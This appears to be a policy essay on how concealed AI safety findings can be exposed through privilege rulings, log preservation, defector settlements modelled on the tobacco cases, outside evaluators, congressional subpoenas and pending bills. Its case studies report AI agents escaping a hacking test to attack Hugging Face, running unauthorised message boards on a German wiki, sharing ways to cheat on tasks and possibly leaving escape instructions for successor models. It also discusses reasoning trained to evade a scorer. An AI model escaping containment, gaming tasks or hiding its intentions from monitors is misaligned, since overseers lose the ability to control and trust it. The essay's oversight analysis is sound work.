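A ruling against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggests that the tobacco decisions on attorney-client privilege could apply to technology companies. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over alleged harm to young users. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception and ruled that Meta could not keep the communications secret. Meta replied that the communications were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

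The ruling concerned particular communications, not tens of thousands of documents sorted by category, and it does not bind other courts. Under it, lawyers may still edit safety reports in some cases. For example, a lawyer might tell an AI developer's staff to remove the words "loss of control" from an incident review. This is ordinary advice if the words were inaccurate, but it could be part of a fraud if they were accurate and the company was about to tell the public that its agents had never escaped. A plaintiff would need the public statement and some evidence connecting the lawyer's advice to it.

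Developers can also have their lawyers commission an incident review from the start. American courts have reached different decisions on whether companies can withhold such reviews after data breaches. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary purposes and another for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the material from the second.

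An AI developer could copy Target's arrangement. A plaintiff would then have to rely on the ordinary investigation and the original agent logs, which would not be privileged. If the logs still existed, the plaintiff's experts might reconstruct much of what the private review had found.

### Logs that a computer can search

Agent logs could make discovery much faster than it was in Minnesota, where lawyers had to read paper documents page by page. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over roughly two and a half days. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 293 hours to read them all, but a computer could search them almost instantly for a particular password, command or web address. Searching for an agent's motive is less reliable, as Wijk and colleagues found when they used AI tools to read transcripts.

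Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Alabama Attorney General wants documents as images of letter-sized pages, with the text and certain details in separate files. This format works well for memos, but for agent logs a state would do better to request the original data files, an explanation of their fields and any software needed to read them.

Logs are also easier to lose than paper records. In their August letter, the attorneys general cited a press report that OpenAI's tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A company may delete old logs automatically to save money or protect users' privacy, without anyone deciding to hide a particular finding.

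Suppose a developer deleted its logs after 30 days. (This period is hypothetical, and OpenAI evidently kept many of its July transcripts for longer.) A preservation letter on 3 August would have saved records from 4 July onwards, including the whole attack on Hugging Face, but not the earliest warning signs from June. If the first demand had been the California subpoena of 30 September, all the July logs would already have been deleted. Anyone who suspects a concealed finding should therefore send a preservation demand immediately, even if a subpoena or lawsuit will take months to prepare.

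A court can order a company to suspend automatic deletion. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this would harm users' privacy, and the obligation to keep new logs ended that September. Internal test logs should raise fewer privacy problems, because most record agents working on artificial tasks.

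If the logs are already lost, the remedy may be weak. Federal judges can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. State rules vary, but a company will usually have a good defence if it deleted the logs under a long-standing schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

Even a complete log may show only what the agents did, not whether anyone at the company noticed. To prove that executives knew about an escape, a plaintiff would also need the monitoring system's alerts, the record of who opened them, and the messages those people sent next.

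## Disclosure by other companies and outside evaluators

In March 1996, while Minnesota was still fighting for the cigarette companies' indexes, one of the defendants, Liggett, settled with five other states and promised to help them against its rivals. Liggett was the smallest of the five leading American manufacturers. A year later it settled with 22 states, including the first five, admitted that smoking causes cancer, and agreed to hand over papers that its rivals considered secret.

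### Why Liggett settled

Liggett belonged to Brooke Group, which the financier Bennett LeBow controlled. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) attributes his decision to the company's finances. Liggett had about 2% of the cigarette market, and Brooke barely broke even. Brooke's long-term debt was about two and a half times the market value of its shares. LeBow owned 56.5% of those shares, so he would receive most of the gain if a gamble succeeded, while the lenders would bear much of the loss if it failed.

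The first settlement cost Liggett very little. According to The New York Times (1997), the company promised the five states $1 million immediately, $440,000 a year for nine years, and 2.5% of its pretax income for 25 years. LeBow was then trying to take over RJR Nabisco, the owner of R.J. Reynolds, and hoped its shareholders would like the terms, but they rejected him the following month.

The settlement of 20 March 1997 was larger. Liggett agreed to pay 25% of its pretax profits for 25 years, and Dahiya and Yermack report an initial payment of $25 million as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* put Liggett's profit in the previous year at about $8 million. If profits had stayed at that level, the yearly share would have been

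25% × $8 million = $2 million,

or $75 million over the whole period, including the initial payment. In a year without a profit, the share would have been zero.

The lawsuits threatened Liggett with much larger payments. The states wanted compensation for smoking-related health costs of about $6 billion a year. If a court had charged Liggett 2% of that, matching its market share, it would have owed $120 million a year, or fifteen times its profit. This is only an illustration, and Liggett would have gone bankrupt long before paying it all. The same settlement would have been expensive for a profitable company, since a quarter of Philip Morris's 1995 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation was about $3 billion.

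LeBow gained even more from the national settlement of November 1998. His early settlements had given Liggett looser advertising restrictions and lower payments than the other companies faced under the national terms. The states would not complete the national settlement while Liggett could undercut its competitors. Philip Morris therefore paid Brooke $300 million for three brands that together had 0.18% of the market, and LeBow accepted the national terms.

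LeBow's rivals could easily attack his credibility. They released part of a 1993 deposition in which he had said under oath that he did not believe tobacco was addictive and did not know whether smoking caused lung cancer. This weakened his public confession but did much less damage to the papers, because they recorded discussions in which his rivals' own lawyers had taken part.

### The papers from the shared defence

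Liggett had papers about its rivals because the companies had defended themselves together. Their in-house lawyers met in a Committee of Counsel to coordinate strategy, and Liggett had notes of the meetings. Philip Morris had also been paying part of Liggett's legal fees. Under the *joint-defence privilege*, companies that face the same lawsuits can share legal advice without losing the right to keep it confidential. A member of the group can normally give up the privilege over its own communications, but not over those of the other members.

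Liggett gave up its own privilege completely. The Washington State Attorney General (1997) announced that Liggett would hand over every relevant record, including those it had withheld as legal advice or work product, and that its employees would give interviews and testify. The same day, the other four companies went to court in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where R.J. Reynolds was based. Judge William Freeman issued a temporary restraining order that barred Liggett from releasing papers over which those companies claimed privilege.

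To get around this, Liggett agreed in the settlement to send the disputed papers under seal to every court hearing a tobacco case, where each judge would decide what the plaintiffs could read. State officials said deliveries to court clerks had already begun. The rivals could still argue that the papers were privileged, but they could no longer keep them from a judge by pressuring Liggett.

The Minnesota court received about 2,000 disputed papers. Ciresi and colleagues report that the rival companies could call as many witnesses as they liked at a three-day hearing in July 1997, but called only one, who discussed two documents. In December, almost nine months after the cooperating company settled, the judge ordered the release of 834 papers. Even with that company's cooperation, the plaintiffs had to wait for a ruling on privilege.

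It is unclear how much Liggett's change of sides achieved. Several experts told The New York Times they expected little effect on the lawsuits, partly because so many damaging papers were already public. The 834 papers were also few compared with the 39,000 the other companies later had to release. Dahiya and Yermack think Liggett's settlements pushed the larger companies into negotiating, and the press reported settlement talks less than a month after the 1997 agreement. But 39 states had sued by the end of June 1997, so the larger companies had other strong reasons to negotiate.

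### What AI developers know about one another

A struggling AI developer might be as willing as LeBow to exchange secrets for lenient treatment, but it may know few of its rivals' secrets. The cigarette companies sold similar products and shared a legal strategy, whereas AI developers compete over research and try to keep their results from one another.

Joint testing gives AI companies a limited view of each other's safety problems. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. The criticism was useful, but the models were already public and both companies had agreed to the testing. Such a test would not reveal an incident log or an internal prototype.

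Developers may share more sensitive information through industry bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer could learn of a rival's finding this way, but it would receive the information in confidence, and other members might stop sharing with it if it published the finding. An attorney general could still subpoena the other members. If a developer had warned them about a dangerous result, their copies of the warning would show what that developer knew and when.

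Employees who move between developers also take knowledge with them. Todor Markov, for example, made his accusation about Sam Altman after leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. But a former employee's nondisclosure agreement still applies at the new job, and the new employer risks a trade secret lawsuit if it asks too many questions about the old one.

Lawsuits against several developers at once could put one of them in a position more like Liggett's. For example, the five companies that advocacy groups sued in November 2026 might share internal risk assessments while preparing a joint defence. If one later settled, the plaintiffs could require it to hand over its own papers and deposit the shared ones with the judge. The other companies might try to prevent this by helping the weakest company with its costs or buying it. Dahiya and Yermack are puzzled that no big cigarette company bought Liggett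 before LeBow could turn against them.

### How the attack on Hugging Face became public

A company attacked by an AI agent has its own records of the attack and can publish them without the developer's permission. Hugging Face announced the July 2026 attack five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility for it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials.

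According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's staff had seen several warning signs by then. The table compares these signs with what the public learned at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security alert that they traced to a hacking test and its message board | Nothing |
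| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over an internal software repository | Nothing |
| 16 July | No link yet between their agents and Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Suspicious activity that they connected to the break-in | Nothing new |
| 21 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI's models were responsible |

On 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI took the compromised repository offline on 5 July but resumed hacking tests two days later. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

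OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible, but it took longer to disclose the earlier warnings. It described the May message boards in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and explained the June alert in its technical report on 26 August, two months after the alert. Someone at OpenAI had each piece of information, but apparently nobody had connected them. A request for "all known escapes" in early July might have produced an honest but badly incomplete answer.

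According to the technical report, OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July about the connection between them. OpenAI has also said it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant that the public announcement of 16 July alerted it.

Hugging Face also published a detailed account before OpenAI did. In late July, Hugging Face released a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement (Fortune, 2026). At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed four more public services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI did not publish its own 37-page report until 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026).

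Hugging Face could see from its own records what the AI agents did on its computers, but it needed OpenAI to explain which models they were and what test they had been taking. OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report. If it had refused, the public might have known about the attack for months without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Many victims would also be less able to investigate than Hugging Face, a technology company that used its own AI tools to analyse the intrusion. A school might not notice an agent on its website, or might mistake it for an ordinary hacker. A business that did notice might prefer a private settlement to telling its customers. If agents never leave the developer's network, there may be no outside victim.

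### How outsiders found the German wiki

In late August 2026, the researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and attributed them to AI agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported their findings on 4 September. The agents had been using the site as a message board since May, partly to share ways of cheating on tasks.

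The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half of the users who signed the messages had names suggesting a connection with the company. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The usernames and the use of Microsoft's cloud would not prove much alone, because anyone can choose a misleading username and Microsoft has many other cloud customers. The employees' visits are better evidence. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks.

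OpenAI said the wiki activity did not belong in a report on the attack on Hugging Face because the two were unrelated. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the technical report, but not to keep it from the public. The company also said it could not respond properly to the findings because the researchers and Reuters had refused to show it their report before publication.

If OpenAI learned of the incident when Reuters's sources say it did, the lag was only weeks. The activity had gone unreported for more than three months. The wiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, but only people familiar with AI testing recognised what they were. Website operators who notice strange automated messages should save a copy before deleting them.

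A search like this needs neither a subpoena nor a developer's permission, and two people were able to do it. But it can find only what agents leave in public places, and it cannot show what the company knew. In this case, that information came from Reuters's unnamed sources.

Reuters also reported that some of OpenAI's own investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity. Four people said that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation. If the four people were right, the company may have avoided learning about incidents that it would then have had to decide whether to disclose.

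### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies in late July to keep systematic logs of agents' misbehaviour and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation. On 29 July METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced the work the same day and said that METR and Redwood Research would publish its terms.

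The report by Wijk and colleagues shows how much of the investigation OpenAI controlled:

- Dates. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- Questions. The two sides agreed on seven. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.
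- Records. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model that had carried out most of the attack.
- Publication. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public.

Under the agreement, the investigators could not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the agents' behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were.

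OpenAI was fairly generous within these limits. It originally planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Without the return visits, they would have had to rely on the sample OpenAI chose.

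The public saw a less complete report than OpenAI did. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the front of the report that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement is a little like a privilege log in a lawsuit, which can show that something important is missing without revealing what it is.

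METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. The investigators also worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator that depends on invitations will face the same pressure. OpenAI's staff may now feel pressure too, because the company later fired the employee who was its technical contact for METR.

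Because of the limit on dates, the agreement did not cover looking for a wider pattern. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues mention that several researchers had told them the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Nine days after they published, Reuters reported that agents had been using the German wiki as an unauthorised message board since May.

An accident investigator with legal powers would have had more freedom than METR and Redwood Research. After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records, decide which questions to pursue, and publish its findings without the airline's approval. No agency has that role for AI. However, such an agency might have taken months to begin work on an incident like this one, while METR and Redwood started at once and published in four weeks.

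Outsiders can also review a company's written account of its own mistake. OpenAI had reported that, while training some recent models, it accidentally let the AI systems scoring their work read the models' private reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that pleases the scorer, which would make bad intentions harder to detect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the effects, and noted that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. A review like this can catch weak reasoning in a disclosure, but it begins only after the company decides to show someone the problem.

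Evaluators are more independent when they run the tests themselves, because they then have their own records. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK government's AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during hacking tests. A developer that dislikes what an evaluator publishes can still refuse to give that evaluator its next unreleased model.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

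On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Koch and his co-authors report that one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary.

A company's contract with its auditor usually determines who may read the results, unless a law or binding standard overrides it. A company can therefore promise to work with an auditor without giving it the right to publish. If the auditor may report only to the executives who hired it, a finding the company has concealed could stay secret. An auditor that also reports to the board or a government agency could get a danger fixed, but the public might still not hear of it.

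The terms of the METR investigation suggest checking whether these contracts let the auditor choose the dates and search the original records. An auditor that can do both is much more likely to find an incident that the company has not mentioned. It should also be able to say publicly that the company refused a request or removed something important. It can disclose a refusal without revealing any security flaw or research method.

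Financial auditing offers a useful model for handling disputes between AI developers and outside evaluators. If the auditor of a company listed on a US stock exchange resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule for AI auditors, outsiders would learn that something might be wrong, even if the finding itself were too dangerous to publish.

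## Congressional hearings and subpoenas

METR and Redwood Research could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them, but a congressional committee can demand documents and sworn testimony without a company's agreement or a lawsuit. It can also decide for itself whether to respect a claim of attorney-client privilege, and it can publish what it receives. Committees used all of these powers against the cigarette companies in the 1990s. Members of Congress have so far relied mostly on letters and invitations to AI developers.

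### A committee's powers and their limits

A committee's questions must serve a legislative purpose, meaning they must concern something Congress could pass a law about. The safety of AI models easily qualifies. Unlike a plaintiff, the committee does not have to show that anyone broke a law or suffered harm.

Each committee's rules determine who must agree to a subpoena. In the House of Representatives, most chairs can issue one alone. Most Senate committees require either the consent of the senior member from the other party or a committee vote. Members of the minority party cannot issue a subpoena or call an official hearing on their own.

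Congressional committees have long maintained that attorney-client privilege does not bind them, because judges created it for use in court. The chair decides whether to accept a company's claim of privilege. Constitutional rights do apply, so witnesses may still refuse to give answers that could incriminate them. The Supreme Court cast some doubt on the committees' position in 2020, when it remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep attorney-client privilege. The Court did not need that remark to decide the case, and committees have not given up their claim.

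A company that objects to a congressional subpoena usually cannot ask a judge to cancel it in advance, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects the committee from such lawsuits. The company has to refuse to comply and wait to see what Congress does. The full House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to federal prosecutors. Contempt is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department may decline to prosecute, and a conviction does not by itself force the company to hand over the documents. The chamber can instead ask a court to order compliance. It can also arrest people who defy it, but it has not used this power since the 1930s.

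Congress can enforce a subpoena against a technology company through the courts, but this is slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, about how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Backpage refused to comply, the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to take it to court, and a judge ordered it to comply that August. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, fifteen months after the subpoena, including evidence that Backpage had deleted incriminating words from advertisements before posting them.

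The committee also decides what to publish. A company can ask it to protect trade secrets or security details but cannot rely on a protective order. The committee can therefore publish an AI safety finding over the company's objections, but this same discretion makes it risky to send the committee instructions for building a weapon.

### Executives under oath in April 1994

On 14 April 1994 Henry Waxman's House subcommittee questioned the heads of seven tobacco companies under oath. Ron Wyden asked each whether he believed nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. Two weeks later DeNoble and Mele told the same subcommittee about their experiments on rats.

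The hearing produced seven sworn public statements that anyone could compare with the companies' files, though it did not reveal any of the companies' research. Within weeks the press was quoting the Yeaman memo. The Justice Department investigated the executives for possible perjury but never charged them. To convict Thomas Sandefur, for example, prosecutors would have had to prove that he privately believed nicotine was addictive, which would have been hard to do with the Yeaman memo, because his company's lawyer had written it three decades earlier.

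A committee questioning the head of an AI company should therefore ask about facts that the company's records can confirm or refute. If asked "Do you believe your models are under control?", the witness can answer much as the tobacco executives did. The witness would find it harder to evade questions about how many times since January an agent had reached a computer outside its test environment, and on what date staff first told the witness about it.

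Waxman lost his chairmanship after Republicans won the House that November. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican from the Richmond area, where Philip Morris was a major employer, took over the full committee, and the investigation ended.

### Thomas Bliley's subpoenas

Three years later, on 13 November 1997, Bliley himself told the four biggest cigarette makers to give his committee 834 documents that they were withholding from the Minnesota court. Deseret News, which called him one of tobacco's "staunchest allies in Congress", reported that the companies let his deadline of 4 December pass. Late that evening he sent them subpoenas requiring the documents by noon the next day. He received the documents on 5 December, according to CDC's *Committee on Commerce Tobacco Documents*.

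Bliley acted because the companies needed legislation from Congress. Their $368 billion settlement with state attorneys general, agreed in June 1997, could not take effect without it and could have given them broad immunity from future lawsuits. Bliley said that Congress had to know about any fraud before considering "unprecedented immunity". He may also have wanted to avoid looking like the industry's protector while he handled its bill. Defying him would have been risky for the companies because he was a friendly chairman whose help they needed.

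The same bargaining position led to another release. At a hearing of Bliley's committee on 29 January 1998, tobacco executives promised to put documents online, and a month later they posted hundreds of thousands, according to CBS News' *Big Tobacco Invades Cyberspace* (1998). Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, said it was "like Dick Nixon taking credit for releasing the Watergate tapes." The companies left out the papers they were still fighting to keep secret.

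The committee later obtained about 39,000 of the disputed papers and published them on 22 April 1998, not on 4 April as the CDC page states. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1998), issued on 22 April, congratulated the committee on releasing thousands of documents "today", and *Web Watch*, an internet column in the journal *Tobacco Control*, gives the same date. A 4 April release would also have come before the Supreme Court's refusal, on 6 April, to delay the Minnesota order, and Oncology NEWS International's *Congress Posts 39,000 Tobacco Documents on the Internet* reports that the committee obtained the papers after that refusal.

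CDC's page also seems to merge two deliveries, because it implies that the whole collection arrived in December 1997. Only the 834 papers can have arrived then, since Minnesota's special master did not recommend releasing the 39,000 until February 1998. The committee released another 400 documents in June 1998. The three sets total about 40,200, which fits the page's figure of "more than 40,000".

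Bliley relied heavily on the Minnesota court. He could ask for exactly 834 documents because Liggett had deposited the disputed papers there, and he had good reason to, because a court-appointed officer had already found evidence of deception in some of them. For the later set, Minnesota's lawyers had spent years identifying the papers and defeating the companies' objections. *Web Watch* notes that the companies refused to give these papers to the committee voluntarily, so Bliley had to issue subpoenas again. But the committee received the papers only after the companies lost in the Supreme Court.

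The committee moved faster than the court and reached a public audience. It had the 834 papers while the Minnesota judge was still considering them, and it put the larger set online about seven months before he opened the remaining disputed papers to the public. But the website was hard to use because it had no search engine. Readers had to look up documents by number in the logs that the companies had compiled to justify keeping the documents secret.

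### Published papers that stayed privileged

Washington state was preparing for its own trial against the tobacco companies and wanted the 39,000 papers too. It argued that the companies had given up their privilege by handing the papers to Bliley, and that documents on the internet were no longer confidential. The Washington State Attorney General's Office (1998) announced on 5 May that Judge George Finkle had rejected both arguments. He found that the companies had taken all reasonable steps to protect their privilege and that giving the papers to Congress was "not voluntary".

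Washington State's lawyers could read the papers on the committee's website, but they could not make the companies produce them for the case. To use them at trial, the state would have to defeat the privilege claims before the judge in its own case, as Minnesota had.

Under Finkle's reasoning, even a company that is willing to cooperate has reason to insist on a subpoena. A developer that voluntarily gives a committee its lawyers' review of an incident may lose the right to withhold that review from plaintiffs. If the committee subpoenas the review, the developer can argue, as the tobacco companies did, that it had no choice. A company that tells committee staff it would prefer a subpoena is therefore not necessarily stalling.

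### Former AI insiders testify

The closest congressional parallel in AI safety to DeNoble's testimony was a hearing on 17 September 2024. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google, also testified.

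Saunders made the most specific disclosure. He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its security controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. If so, the company had left a serious danger in place without telling the public. His account was broadly consistent with the security memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner had described three months earlier, but neither man released a document that outsiders could examine.

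The subcommittee could have subpoenaed security reviews from the period Saunders described, using his testimony to work out roughly what to ask for, as Bliley had used Minnesota's list. There is no public sign that it did.

Congress also heard from developers directly. Sam Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, at a hearing mainly about competition with China and how lightly to regulate AI. In December 2025 a group of senators wrote to eight AI companies about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm among children. According to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, 2025), the letters asked for commitments to disclose safety information consistently. The letters were more about what companies would publish in future than what was already in their files.

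### Letters about the escaped agents

The attack on Hugging Face led to much more pointed questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also wrote to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking him to arrange public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies under oath. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that only Johnson and the committee chairs, all Republicans, could schedule such hearings.

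Both companies replied without sending the logs that the letters had requested. OpenAI did explain that when a monitor raises an alarm, staff must now pause the agents' activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). But the logs would show what the agents had done before these safeguards existed.

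Casar told both companies on 2 September that their answers were insufficient. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) reproduces his complaint that Anthropic had not addressed his question about how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told anyone. The answer would depend on what counts as acting outside the container, as with California's figure of more than 80 for OpenAI, but Anthropic could have given a number along with its definition.

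Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, made a similar complaint about OpenAI. He said the company was "refusing to tell" members of Congress who had asked about other incidents, according to Koch and his co-authors. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had been slow, but he was referring to its delays in general and did not say why the company had not answered the members.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was in a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee on disaster management. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 10 September that the subcommittee was investigating the attack. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its report. He asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, and for documents about the incident and the company's internal policies. Also on 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked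 OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies examine information about its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

It is a federal crime to knowingly give false information to an investigation that a committee or subcommittee has authorised. A false answer to Hawley's subcommittee could therefore lead to prosecution, while the same answer to a group of minority members might not. Neither letter could force OpenAI to answer. Casar wrote again on 29 October, about the three dismissed researchers. Constantin reports that Casar also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

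No committee is publicly known to have compelled an AI developer to hand over internal safety documents. One may have done so secretly, since committees sometimes issue subpoenas without announcing them, but the known inquiries into the attack all began with letters. Congress has subpoenaed some AI developers on other subjects. In March 2025, for instance, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Google's parent company, Alphabet, over the Biden administration's influence on what Google removed from its platforms.

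A committee that wanted to go further could already name some of the records it needed. It could demand the details behind California's count of more than 80 incidents, the warnings about monitoring that two employees reportedly gave OpenAI's executives, and the fuller, private version of the investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has that version, and the investigators presumably kept a copy. Their agreement with OpenAI would not normally excuse them from obeying a subpoena.

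Such a subpoena may become more likely in 2027. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas once the Democrats take control of Congress in January. They were writing mainly about the chipmaker Nvidia, whose board already seemed likely to receive subpoenas over chips diverted to China. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and members who could only write letters in 2026 will be in the majority. A House subpoena issued in the last weeks of the old Congress would have little effect, because it would lapse when the new Congress begins.

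AI developers also want legislation from Congress. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to relieve companies of the burden of differing state AI laws. A committee considering such a law could follow Bliley's example and ask for the developers' incident records first.

### Bills that would provide regular access

A subpoena reaches records that a committee already has some reason to seek. Several bills would instead give the government, or organisations working under its rules, a regular view of what developers know. Hashim and colleagues describe three main proposals as of 4 December 2026, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department:

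- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

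The SAFE AI Act would do the most to expose a concealed finding about an unreleased model. Evaluators would test a prototype before the company's own staff started using it, so they would not have to rely on a leaker to learn that it was dangerous. They would report to the government, and the public might learn nothing, but a committee could then request the results from the regulator as well as from the company.

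The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, would have required independent audits and incident reports. Its text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, but defines a catastrophic risk by the same high thresholds of injury and damage as California's SB 53. If its reporting duties depended on that definition, a company might not have had to report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

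Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and models. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, calls the bill a great first step but criticises it for not requiring disclosure to the evaluators before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

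None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day and the president signed it at once, those measures would not apply until July 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.
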